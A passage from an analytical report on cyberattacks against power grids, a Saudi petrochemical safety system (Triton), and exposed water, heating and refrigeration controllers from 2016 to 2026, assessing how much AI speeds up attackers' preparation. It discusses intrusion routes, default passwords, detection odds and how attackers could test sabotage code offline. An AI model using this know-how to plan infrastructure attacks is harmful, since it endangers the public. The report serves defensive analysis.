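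Using MicroSCADA saved the attackers most of the programming that the 2016 attack had required. They did not need modules for the grid's communication standards, because MicroSCADA could relay the commands to the substations. The attackers also benefited because the victim was running a version that the manufacturer no longer supported.

Proska and colleagues estimate that the control-system part of the attack may have taken as little as two months to develop. They count from the attackers' probable arrival on the MicroSCADA computer to 23 September, the date stamp on one of the files. The attackers may have had earlier work to build on. The 2016 software specifically targeted MicroSCADA files for deletion, so people in or close to the same group had dealt with the product more than five years earlier.

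Proska and colleagues do not say how many customers lost power, how long the outage lasted or how the victim restored supply. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) calls the outage temporary. It is therefore unclear whether the shorter preparation led to a smaller blackout than in 2015.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report* a month later. In August 2026, its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack on another, smaller heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 residents.

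The attackers entered the wind and solar farms' networks through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. At each farm, they disabled communication and control devices in the substation that connects it to the grid, often by logging in with passwords that nobody had changed since installation. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely.

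The turbines and panels kept generating because they did not need the damaged devices. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but its analysis indicates that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

At the large heat and power plant, CERT Polska found suspicious activity from March 2025 onwards, though it could not confirm that one group was behind all of it. The intruders stole passwords and took a particular interest in computers connected with industrial control. On 29 December they tried to erase the plant's data. Security software detected changes to decoy files and halted the erasure on more than 100 machines where the malware was already running. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly altered version, which also failed.

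The attackers reached the smaller heat and power plant by a route that CERT Polska had never seen in a real attack. A mobile router at a wind farm gave them access to the private mobile data network that the distribution company used to communicate with remote sites. Any device on this network could contact any other, including a plant controller that still had its factory password.

The attackers explored the plant's network from 18 to 25 December. On the morning of 29 December they stopped several PLCs and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. Starting at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, staff reset the PLCs and reloaded their programs from backups. No customer lost heat or power.

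The plant first blamed contractors doing maintenance, and CERT Polska investigated only because it knew of the other attacks. Waterfall classed the Polish attack as a near miss in its yearly count, even though stopping a steam turbine is a physical effect. The count may also omit similar cases that companies blamed on ordinary faults.

CERT Polska found only one piece of code that a language model had probably written, the data-destroying script used against the manufacturing company. One function differs in style from the rest of the script and contains comments that make no sense. It overwrites about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but so inefficiently that overwriting the whole file would have been quicker. These signs suggest that AI assisted the attack on this company, which is outside the energy sector. CERT Polska mentions no such signs in the malware from the energy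 sites, although code written by a model doesn't always show them.

The attackers automated some of the damage. At the farms, the attack went through devices in order of network address, and when it failed on one device, it did not continue to the next in that part of the network. An AI agent that read the result would probably have moved on, so this looks more like a simple script.

It is also uncertain whether the attackers had experience from Ukraine. CERT Polska linked the servers and routers used in the attack to the group Berserk Bear, but could not establish whether Sandworm took part. ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to Sandworm, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*.

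### How short preparation already was

| Attack | First known access to effect | Known time in the control network | Made for the attack | Power lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | More than 6 months | Unknown | Firmware to disable substation communications | About 225,000 customers, for up to 6 hours |
| December 2016 | Between 7 weeks and almost a year | 16 days | Modules for four communication standards | A large part of Kyiv, for about an hour |
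| October 2022 | About 4 months | Up to 3 months | A list of commands for the victim's own software | Unknown number of customers, temporarily |
| December 2025, smaller Polish plant | At least 11 days | 11 days | No special malware found | None |

These figures do not fall steadily over time. The 2016 blackout came 16 days after the attackers' first known step in the control network, close to the 11 days at the Polish plant nine years later. Both figures are minimums, because investigators can date only the traces they find, and the attackers in the Polish case destroyed many of theirs. The 2016 attackers had also written their modules in advance, and nobody outside the group knows how long that took.

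The attackers had found several ways to save time without AI. They reused their own software, borrowed other people's, and used the victims' own software against them. At many Polish sites, they logged in with factory passwords. Proska and colleagues expected that Sandworm could quickly develop similar attacks on control products from other manufacturers.

Short preparation alone is therefore not evidence of AI. An attack that goes from access to working commands in two months is no faster than Sandworm's in 2022, and a week of reconnaissance followed by crude sabotage is no more remarkable. Better evidence would be an AI company's records of the attackers' sessions with its model, or a small group carrying out more tailored attacks at once than its members could prepare by hand.

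The comparison also affects how much credit AI should get when it does take part in an attack. If agents prepared an attack like that of October 2022 in one month, they would halve the time that Sandworm needed. Compared with the 2015 attack, they would seem to cut preparation by five months or more, but better methods had already brought most of that reduction by 2022.

### Speed, intensity and control

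Shorter preparation does not necessarily make an attack more useful. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued that hackers face a trade-off between speed (how soon an operation has its effect), intensity (how much harm it does) and control (how far the attackers can determine what happens). Increasing one tends to reduce the other two.

Maschmeyer explains these operations as a form of subversion. The attackers turn a system against its owner, so they depend on its flaws, have to learn how it works and may lose access if the owner notices them. If they hurry, they learn less, and the effect is likely to be smaller or harder to predict. To do more harm, they have to interfere with more of the system, which takes longer and gives the owner more chances to catch them.

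Maschmeyer examined five major disruptive operations against Ukraine, including the blackouts of 2015 and 2016, and concluded that the trade-off had limited the strategic value of all five. NotPetya, which attackers released through Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, is an example of the loss of control. The malware did enormous damage but also spread to companies around the world.

Cheaper technical labour could weaken the trade-off between speed, intensity and control if it lets attackers work faster without losing intensity or control. If they have to give up some of either to gain speed, the trade-off still holds and they have only chosen a different balance within it.

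Proska and colleagues note that Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid narrowed in scope, probably because the war required a faster pace. In 2015 and 2016, besides opening breakers, the attackers tried to disable backup power, communications or relays, and wiped computers in the control network. In October 2022 they sent commands to the breakers and wiped computers only in the office network. This attack needed less preparation but did less to prolong the outage.

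The failed relay tool of 2016 suggests that cheaper labour could also weaken the trade-off. An agent that reviewed and tested the code might well have caught the mistake, giving the attackers a working tool on the same date. Physical damage would still not have been certain, because it also depended on the state of the equipment and on how Ukrenergo restored power.

Secrecy is harder to judge. Suppose that attackers face a small risk of discovery on each day they spend in a network, a, and another each time they do something there, b. If they stay for T days and take N actions, their chance of remaining undiscovered is roughly

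P = e^(−aT − bN)

If a nine-month (270-day) operation carries a 1% daily risk of detection and the attackers' actions add no risk, the attackers have about a 7% chance of staying hidden. If agents do the same work in 27 days, the chance rises to about 76%. But if the same total risk comes entirely from the actions, the chance stays at about 7%, because the agents still take the same number of actions.

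The cases suggest that both kinds of risk are often small, because many owners do not watch their systems closely or do not respond. Nobody stopped the attackers in 2016 when they tried a password on more than 100 computers in quick succession. At the large Polish plant, security software detected a probable attempt to steal passwords months before December, yet the intrusions continued. A response to the destructive act itself finally stopped the attackers there, and they could not have avoided that response by preparing faster.

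AI agents may do more to increase the number of targets attackers can prepare for. The 2015 attackers prepared for three companies with three different control programs, while the 2025 attackers struck 30 farms but did much the same shallow damage at each and could not have endangered the grid. Agents might allow a small team to study 30 sites as thoroughly as Sandworm studied three. To cause a large blackout, the team would also need to know which sites matter to the grid as a whole and to overcome the manual recovery that ended the Ukrainian outages within hours.

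Some objections to Maschmeyer's argument are unrelated to AI. Five operations against one country in a single conflict are a narrow basis for a general rule, and the sample cannot include operations that stayed secret. Some attackers also care little about control. A group that wants publicity may be satisfied with any visible disruption and may not mind if the owner detects the intrusion afterwards.

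Strategic value also depends on what else the attacker is doing. A brief blackout achieves little by itself, but it may be useful during a missile attack, when repair crews and officials are already overstretched. Proska and colleagues did not have enough evidence to say whether Sandworm coordinated with the missile forces in October 2022, but they thought the group may have had its attack ready by 23 September and waited for the right moment.

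If so, the date of the blackout depended on the missile campaign, and faster work would not have brought it forward. If the attackers broke in on 15 June, they took 38 days to reach the control software and 62 days to prepare the attack, then waited another 17. With agents that did the first two stages ten times as fast, they could have started on 30 September and still struck on 10 October. The victim would have had ten days to catch them instead of almost four months.

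## The attack on a Saudi plant's safety system

Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that shut equipment down to prevent accidents such as fires and releases of poisonous gas. These accidents can't be undone, whereas utility crews can often close an opened breaker within hours. In 2017 intruders reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast with malware called Triton, also called Trisis or HatMan. They set off two shutdowns, and the second exposed them before they had achieved whatever they intended.

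E&E News, a US energy news service, identified the plant in 2019 as Petro Rabigh, a 3,000-acre complex founded by Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) noted that no company had yet come forward as the victim.

### What the safety system was there to prevent

The controllers monitored the plant's burners and its sulfur recovery unit, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. The sulfur unit handles hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous and flammable gas.

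Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes how these controllers guard against their own failures. Each one has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. If all three fail, the outputs can still move to a safe position. The designers accept some unnecessary shutdowns to keep the chance of missing a real danger low.

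Safety systems do not directly control the process, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security noted, quoting the US government's control-system response team, ICS-CERT. Disabling one therefore does harm only when something else goes wrong. For example, a burner may keep receiving fuel after its flame goes out until it explodes, or hydrogen sulfide may build up past the level that would normally shut down the plant.

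An attacker could disable the safety system and wait for a fault, but might wait a long time. Suppose a fault requires an emergency shutdown once every ten years on average, and the attacker keeps the safety system disabled for three months. The chance of such a fault in that time is about 2.5%. If a relief valve would prevent the accident 99 times out of 100, the chance of an accident falls to about one in 4,000.

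To cause an accident on a chosen date, the attacker also has to cause the fault. The attacker must manipulate the ordinary control system and know where in the process a missing shutdown leads to damage that no physical device would prevent. Dragos thought an attacker probably couldn't learn all of this by spying on the network. Jeffries and colleagues list physical protections that include relief valves, dikes that contain spilled material, and safety circuits built from relays, which are harder to attack by computer.

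### From first access to discovery

Accounts differ on when the intruders got in. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues report in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the intruders were in the plant's networks for almost a year before they reached the safety system's engineering workstation. Since the first shutdown came in June 2017, they must have been inside by about the middle of 2016.

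Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, gave an earlier date in an interview for Rhysider's podcast *Darknet Diaries*. He said the intruders first broke in during 2014, studied the safety system, left, and came back in 2017 with malware made for it. Miller and colleagues also found tools dating from 2014, but a tool can be much older than the break-in it is used for. The operation therefore took at least a year, and perhaps three.

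On a Saturday in June 2017, one safety controller shut down part of the plant. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, tested it on site and took it back to their lab. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant resumed operating. They may have missed the malware because it was in memory that a restart clears.

At 7:43 p.m. on Friday 4 August, six controllers failed and the plant shut down again. Operators saw nothing wrong with the process. This time investigators found that somebody outside the plant had logged in to the engineering workstation and sent new code to the controllers. A physical key on each controller determines whether engineers can change its program over the network. Staff had left six keys in the position that allows changes, and according to Rhysider, operators had been dismissing daily alerts about the keys.

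The plant was down for more than a week, and the intruders were still in its networks. After the first outside investigators copied the contents of the workstation, somebody deleted the malware from it. After the company changed its passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders redirected the codes to themselves, E&E News reports. The company then hired FireEye, the security firm that owned Mandiant at the time. FireEye made the case public in December 2017 without naming the victim.

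### The evidence against a Moscow institute

Iran was an early suspect because it had a motive and investigators found signs that a group linked to Iran had probed the plant's networks. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) points instead to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state-owned laboratory in Moscow. Somebody used an internet address registered to the institute to support the intrusion and to follow news coverage of Triton. A user name in one of the tested files led to a person who had apparently been a professor there. The intruders also created files at times that fit a Moscow working day.

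FireEye had high confidence that the institute supported the intrusion, but no specific evidence that the institute wrote Triton. It inferred that the institute had the necessary expertise, partly because one of the institute's divisions works on protecting critical infrastructure. Jeffries and colleagues later cited this analysis as finding that the institute had developed the malware, which is a stronger claim than FireEye made. Lee declined to name a country, and told Rhysider that companies often claim high confidence based on evidence that a government would rate lower.

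The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute in October 2020, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reported. In June 2021 a grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there, on charges of conspiring and attempting to damage an energy facility and conspiring to commit computer fraud. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* made the charges public in March 2022. Prosecutors also allege that between February and July 2018 the conspirators studied similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into their owner's computers.

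No court has yet tested these allegations. According to CyberScoop, the State Department offered a $10 million reward for information, and the Treasury added Gladkikh, the institute's director and his deputy to its sanctions list. The 2020 sanctions had not ended the group's work. On the day the charges became public, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the group was still targeting the global energy sector.

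### What the intruders were trying to do

A SANS commentary published soon after the discovery pointed out that the ordinary control system would have been an easier target for attackers who only wanted to stop the plant, and offered more ways to do it. Its author concluded that Triton was probably half of a larger attack and asked where the other half was. That half would be malware that pushed the process into a dangerous state while the safety system failed to respond.

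Nobody has publicly reported finding it. Miller and colleagues established that the intruders had a foothold in the ordinary control system but didn't use it to manipulate the process or to learn how the plant worked. Part of Triton's purpose is also unknown. Dragos never received the files containing the replacement program for the controllers, and Marina Krotofil, who analysed the malware at FireEye, told Rhysider that investigators had not found a component designed to do damage.

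SANS raised the possibility that the attackers may have used the plant for practice, which would explain why a Russian institute attacked a Saudi company while relations between the two governments were improving. Lee rejected the idea that it was only an exercise, although he thought the attackers could have learned from it. People who spoke to E&E News believed that the intruders meant to keep hidden access until they needed it. This fits their behaviour best, since they put most of their effort into staying on the controllers. If so, they could have left the work on the process itself for later.

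### Testing on a running refinery

The intruders had worked out the controllers' private communication protocol and found a flaw that the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, did not know about. (Dragos' early report had concluded that Triton exploited no flaw.) They probably practised on the same type of controller. Dragos assumed they had tested the malware away from the plant, and the hardware is not hard to get. A team from the security company Nozomi re-created the attack on a type of controller that sold online for $5,000 to $10,000, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Release Free TRITON/TRISIS Malware Detection Tools*.

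The Triton malware failed at the plant at least twice. Jeffries and colleagues report that the controllers shut down in August because a check on the code failed, and that researchers have since made Triton work in test environments. Either the intruders tested too little, or the plant's controllers differed from theirs in some way that mattered. The plant's controllers ran programs written for that site and exchanged signals with real equipment all day, whereas a controller on a test bench runs whatever program its owner loads and isn't connected to plant equipment.

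The same people had a much better way of testing their ordinary hacking tools, because they could repeat the tests without touching the victim's network. In 2017 one of these tools kept failing on the victim's computers, probably because antivirus software blocked it. FireEye found that somebody soon tried a modified version in a separate testing environment and the intruders used the tool at the plant again the next day.

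The intruders had no such arrangement for the refinery. When a programmer ruins a controller in a lab, as later happened during AI-assisted research on another device, only the controller is lost. At the plant, a mistake stopped production and brought in the manufacturer. It also ended the experiment, because the intruders could not see how the process would have responded to a working version of their code once it had shut down. A different mistake might have left the plant running without protection and caused an accident the intruders had not planned.

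The intruders' caution also worked against them. They contacted the controllers outside working hours, when fewer people could respond to alarms. But nobody had authorised changes for a Friday evening, so the new code was obviously suspicious once investigators checked the logs. The intruders had been lucky in June, when the manufacturer treated the first shutdown as an equipment problem, but they apparently tried again without correcting their own error.

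### Which of these difficulties a model could solve

The table separates the work according to where an attacker could do it. The last column is an estimate, since Triton predates today's models.

| Difficulty | Where an attacker could solve it | How much a model could help |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating with the controller and changing its program | On a bought controller | A great deal |
| Avoiding the error that shut the plant down | On a bought controller set up like the plant's | A great deal, if the copy is close enough |
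| Knowing which safety limits matter most | In the plant's documents and from its engineers | With the documents, but not with what nobody wrote down |
| Causing a dangerous fault at the right moment | On the plant or a faithful simulation of it | Little without data on how the plant behaves near its limits |
| Knowing whether the physical protections work | At the plant | Very little |

The error that exposed the intruders is near the top of the table, where models help most. An agent with a suitable controller could run many tests overnight and might well have found the problem before June. Triton's failure is therefore weak evidence that a similar attempt would fail today. It was weak evidence even in 2017. *HatMan*, by the US government's ICS-CERT, found no reason to think the malware's makers hadn't fixed its bugs.

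Nozomi's founder, Andrea Carcano, said that somebody with a little knowledge and patience could build such an attack at home. Schneider Electric replied that it would still take a skilled attacker. Carcano's team had an easier task than the original attackers because it could work from Triton, and the controller it attacked was not connected to a refinery. His claim is plausible for the first row of the table and perhaps the second, but his experiment did not test what the other rows describe.

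A simulation might replace some of the missing tests. To simulate the invented water tank in the first section, an attacker needs only the tank's size, two flow rates and the position of the float switch. A sulfur recovery unit involves chemical reactions, heat and worn equipment, and an agent would have to estimate much of this from the plant's records. Those records mostly describe normal operation and contain little about conditions beyond the safety limits, because the safety system stops the plant before it reaches them. The simulation would therefore be least reliable for those conditions, which are the ones the attacker most needs to predict.

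Without a good simulation, an agent would have to learn by trial and error on the plant itself. The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested failed in most of their runs, which did no harm because the plants were simulated. At Petro Rabigh, two known failures were enough to bring in investigators, so a faster agent might only have reached the second failure sooner.

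## Attacks on exposed water and heating controllers, 2023 to 2026

Many water utilities have connected pump controllers to the internet, often through a cellular modem so that staff can check a remote station without driving there. Attackers can reach these controllers without most of the work required at Petro Rabigh, where intruders needed at least a year to reach a safety system inside a guarded network. Attacks on exposed controllers need little reconnaissance or tailoring, which leaves less preparation for AI to shorten. Even so, US agencies reported in August 2026 that attackers were using AI to write tools for these controllers.

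### Pipedream, Lviv and the first CyberAv3ngers attacks

Triton worked on one family of controllers. Pipedream, a toolkit that US agencies and security companies made public in April 2022, could attack PLCs from Schneider Electric and Omron, as well as servers that use a common industrial communication standard. Dragos thought a state had built it. Investigators found it before anyone was known to have used it against a plant, so the damage it could have done is uncertain. But it shows that a well-funded team could prepare attacks on several manufacturers' equipment before today's AI models existed.

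In January 2024 attackers cut off the heating in more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos analysed the malware, which it named FrostyGoop, and found that it sent commands in Modbus, a decades-old protocol used by equipment from many manufacturers. The heating controllers then reported wrong measurements and malfunctioned. The malware was simple, but the attackers may have entered the heating company's network through a router nine months before the attack.

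Hackers using the name CyberAv3ngers, whom the US government links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), carried out most of the later attacks in this section, but they began with cruder ones. In November 2023 they started breaking into Israeli-made Unitronics PLCs. These devices were exposed to the internet with default passwords, according to *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners. The hackers put a message on the screens declaring all equipment made in Israel a "legal target", and the FBI reported victims in several US states and other countries.

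One victim was the water authority of Aliquippa, near Pittsburgh, where the hackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line. The authority took the system offline and switched to manual operation, and CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) reported no known risk to the water. Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems* describes the campaign as probably opportunistic. An opportunistic attacker needs a list of exposed devices and a factory password, but no knowledge of the equipment the devices control.

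### A human baseline of 26 hours

In September 2025 the hacktivist group TwoNet broke into a decoy water treatment plant run by the security company Forescout, which recorded what the intruders did. They logged in with a default password and about 26 hours later were disrupting the plant. They defaced the operator screen, disconnected the PLCs from it, changed set points and disabled alarms. TwoNet took the plant for a real one and boasted online about the attack.

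The 26 hours are a useful baseline for how quickly people of modest skill can attack an unfamiliar plant. They include any time the intruders spent asleep or doing something else, so the work itself probably took much less time. A member of the group may also have consulted a chatbot, so the baseline is for an operation that people ran, but not necessarily without AI. The decoy treated no water, so the attack could not show whether the changed set points would have harmed anyone.

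An agent that did the same work ten times as fast would need 2.6 hours. The owner would have almost a day less to notice the intruders, but at a small utility where nobody checks the logs, the faster attack would be about as likely to succeed as the slower one.

### The April advisory and the July wave

On 7 April 2026 the FBI, CISA, the NSA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting internet-connected PLCs in several critical sectors. EPA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names the large US manufacturer Rockwell Automation as one of the affected makers.

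Besides defacing screens, the hackers rewrote control and safety logic, which degraded alarms and left operators unable to see or control the process, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), which cites the advisory. Such changes don't always require knowledge of the process, since an attacker who only wants to stop it can delete parts of the program without understanding what they do.

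The agencies updated the advisory on 22 July. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)*, a notice from the US water industry's information-sharing centre, reports that the update added Schneider Electric and Siemens to the list of manufacturers whose PLCs the hackers had targeted. It also describes how the hackers stole project files by using the manufacturers' own configuration software on rented servers.

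Around the same time, attackers hit water utilities in several states at once. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported on 31 July that some utilities had told residents to boil their water and others had taken their systems offline and switched to manual operation. The attackers mostly interfered with access to the controllers. CISA said they changed passwords to lock operators out and disconnected the PLCs from the utilities' networks.

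The physical effects came from pumps and valves that no longer operated as the utility needed. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding. Pressure normally keeps groundwater out of the pipes, so a utility that loses it may have to issue a boil-water notice even if nobody has tampered with the treatment. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports that officials had found no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

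A month later, CISA reported malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water and wastewater systems during July, most commonly through PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). More than 30 of the communities attacked that month were in Minnesota. CISA's count includes systems that attackers targeted but did not disrupt, although *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes some operational disruption.

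The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so the attackers targeted roughly one in 1,500. That is still a large number of attacks on control systems, given that Waterfall counted 57 with physical consequences worldwide in 2025.

Press reports in 2026 also described a cyberattack that shut down a British power plant for four days, which would be longer than any of the Ukrainian blackouts with a known duration. But the length of a shutdown is a poor measure of how much preparation the attack took, because a plant may stay closed while its owner checks every controller for changes.

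### Why most towns kept their water

The FBI found that the effect on a utility depended on what the compromised PLC was used for, which model it was and whether staff could run the equipment by hand. Compromising a PLC that only monitors a tank can leave staff unable to see the tank's status, while compromising one that runs a pump can interrupt the supply.

ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* describes two of the Minnesota cases. In Braham, public works staff noticed a problem with the well that fills the town's water tower. They cut off the compromised system, reloaded a saved copy and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. The tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days, which gave staff time to respond, as storage did in the first section's invented tank example.

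In Plymouth, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump sewage up to a higher pipe. They disconnected the devices from the cellular network and switched to manual operation. A lift station generally has far less storage than a water tower, so workers have to get there sooner. Sixteen sites are also a lot for one city's crew to run by hand, and CISA reported that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period.

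This suggests that speed could cause more harm in an attack on every pump station in one large city than in an attack on a hundred towns at once. Each town has its own crew to restart its pumps, whereas the city has a single crew, which is more likely to have too few people to restart every station by hand. Automation could help with either kind of attack.

### Eighteen months of building tools

On 30 November 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of CyberAv3ngers' preparations. The study, done with Siemens, covered January 2025 to July 2026. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that the group had built up a rotating fleet of more than 65 rented servers in Europe, equipped with commercial engineering software. The group had controlled one of them since January 2024, more than two years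 before the April advisory.

The targets were water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) reports that the group went from targeting one manufacturer's equipment to targeting equipment from several. On one server in Switzerland, the group added support for another kind of industrial equipment or protocol roughly every month between March and June 2026. The last addition was software for communicating with the supervisory systems above the PLCs.

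Unit 42 found no custom malware, and Siemens found no previously unknown flaws in its industrial products. The hackers probably connected to exposed PLCs with the software engineers use, which reduced the programming they had to do and made their traffic look like ordinary maintenance. Sandworm had similarly reduced its programming work in October 2022 by sending commands through its victim's own control software.

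The IntelFusions and ThreatRoundup accounts of Unit 42's study don't mention any use of AI. This is only weak evidence that the group didn't use it. Unit 42 studied rented servers and the traffic between them and their targets, where a hacker who asks a chatbot to explain a manual leaves no trace.

The group was already using the servers during the 18 months, so that period is not the time needed to prepare one attack. On 24 November 2025, nine of the servers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations, or about 276 per organisation, which an ordinary scanning program can send in minutes. In March 2026, other traffic from the group reached control networks at a US state government and at academic institutions. Once a group has such servers running, preparing to attack one more exposed controller may take very little time.

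Unit 42 found that the group targeted the British energy sector, but this does not establish that the group caused the reported four-day shutdown. Linking the group to the shutdown would require evidence from the plant, such as a record of a connection from one of the group's servers.

### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

The clearest official finding about AI concerns separate activity. On 19 August 2026 the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were preparing to exploit Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The models at risk include some that Siemens makes for safety systems.

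The attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed controllers that ran outdated software or had weak or default passwords. They used AI to write scripts from publicly available information, meant to get into the controllers, obtain passwords or make the devices stop responding. They disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program, and the attackers used AI to revise the scripts quickly.

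The agencies judged that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools, and that it would help attackers adapt when defenders respond. They gave no measurement, such as how long a script took to write or how skilled its author was, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

The scripts also relied heavily on earlier human work, an open-source library for communicating with Siemens controllers. A competent programmer could have used it to build a similar tool without AI, and people with less skill could have adapted published examples. Someone who could not program may well have needed AI, but the advisory does not establish that the attackers lacked that skill.

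The agencies judged that the activity was probably persistent reconnaissance to develop capabilities and prepare for later attacks. The attackers were testing their methods on particular PLC models and reading data to understand the sites. They also changed some data, which the agencies thought might have been a test or preparation. The advisory lists disruption, equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences, but reports no actual cases.

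By the definitions used here, this activity is AI-assisted, because an AI model wrote code but there is no evidence that it chose the targets or carried out intrusions by itself. Of the five kinds of work, AI helped with access, reconnaissance, and the part of tailoring that involves making a tool work on a given controller model. Nothing in the advisory suggests that the attackers had tested what their changes would do to a physical process.

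### What connects the scripts to the water attacks

The July attacks on water systems had physical effects, but investigators have not publicly shown that the attackers used AI. In the August advisory, the agencies reported AI use in the Siemens activity but no physical effects. The evidence therefore does not support the conclusion that AI let hackers shut down American water pumps.

The two sets of attacks may have a common source. Both sets of attackers looked for exposed controllers and were interested in the water sector, and the July update to the advisory on Iranian hackers had just added a Siemens model. Anomali, which sells threat intelligence, attributes the Siemens activity to CyberAv3ngers on its page *Iran / Israel Conflict* (2026), but the agencies named no one.

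Even the attribution of the water attacks is incomplete. The Maryland Rural Water Association's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* described attribution as pending while federal agencies investigated, and noted that the attacks coincided with the Iranian activity in the April advisory. In late August, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still referred to suspected Iran-linked groups.

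The tools also differ. Unit 42 thinks CyberAv3ngers probably connected with standard engineering software, whereas the August advisory describes custom scripts. A group can use both, and CyberAv3ngers had already shown an interest in scripts. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to the group. Their users had asked ChatGPT about default PLC passwords and drafted scripts for industrial protocols, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). The suspicion is therefore reasonable, but it rests on similar interests and timing rather than shared servers or code.

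### The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026

After August, the most damaging attacks on exposed controllers hit refrigeration. On 11 and 12 October, attackers changed settings at around 700 French grocery stores. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports extensive food losses and at least 15 fires. The attackers also caused moderate disruption at several small hydroelectric sites. France blamed Shahid Kaveh, an IRGC unit that US agencies regard as the same group as CyberAv3ngers.

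A second wave followed on the night of 1 November. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) lists affected retailers in countries from Portugal to Finland. The attackers also tampered with cold storage at three sites of the French blood service. The French report on the October attacks does not cover this wave, so the official attribution applies only to the first.

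Much of the equipment came from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Sekoia found more than 2,700 Danfoss systems reachable from the internet on 11 October, about 1,700 of them in France. Most ran outdated software with known flaws. The attackers also changed the alarm thresholds so maintenance staff would not notice the problem for hours.

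These attacks needed more process knowledge than changing a password does, because somebody had to know which settings would spoil food without setting off the alarms. But the same knowledge worked at hundreds of stores, because many had bought similar equipment for the same purpose. Water utilities' pumps, tanks and pipes vary more from town to town, so an attack that empties one town's water tower may do nothing in the next.

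In May 2026 intruders manipulated the refrigeration at a large food plant and destroyed its compressors. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The article draws on a review of about 40 incidents by the security company Kaspersky, and argues that the few attacks that damaged machinery differ from the rest in how well the attackers understood the process. Claims that AI supplied some of this knowledge rest mainly on an earlier attack in Israel.

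Omri Segev Moyal, whose company Profero investigated the Israeli attack, believes AI helped. In NPR's *A new cold war* (2026), Moyal says the intruders first tried simple things, then very quickly came to understand the system. They tried so many configurations in a short time that, Moyal says, "It wasn't human". Moyal blames a different Iran-linked group, Cyber Isnaad Front.

The speed is good evidence of automation, but a simple program can also try many configurations quickly. Stronger evidence of an AI agent would be that each attempt built on the result of the one before. The NPR account does not show whether this happened. Moyal's word for the later attempts, "bombard", fits a program working through a long list at least as well as a model reasoning about compressors. Trial and error exposed the intruders at Petro Rabigh, but in Israel it destroyed the machine within one night, because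 the intruders had disabled the alerts and did not need the equipment to survive their mistakes.

### AI on the group's own servers

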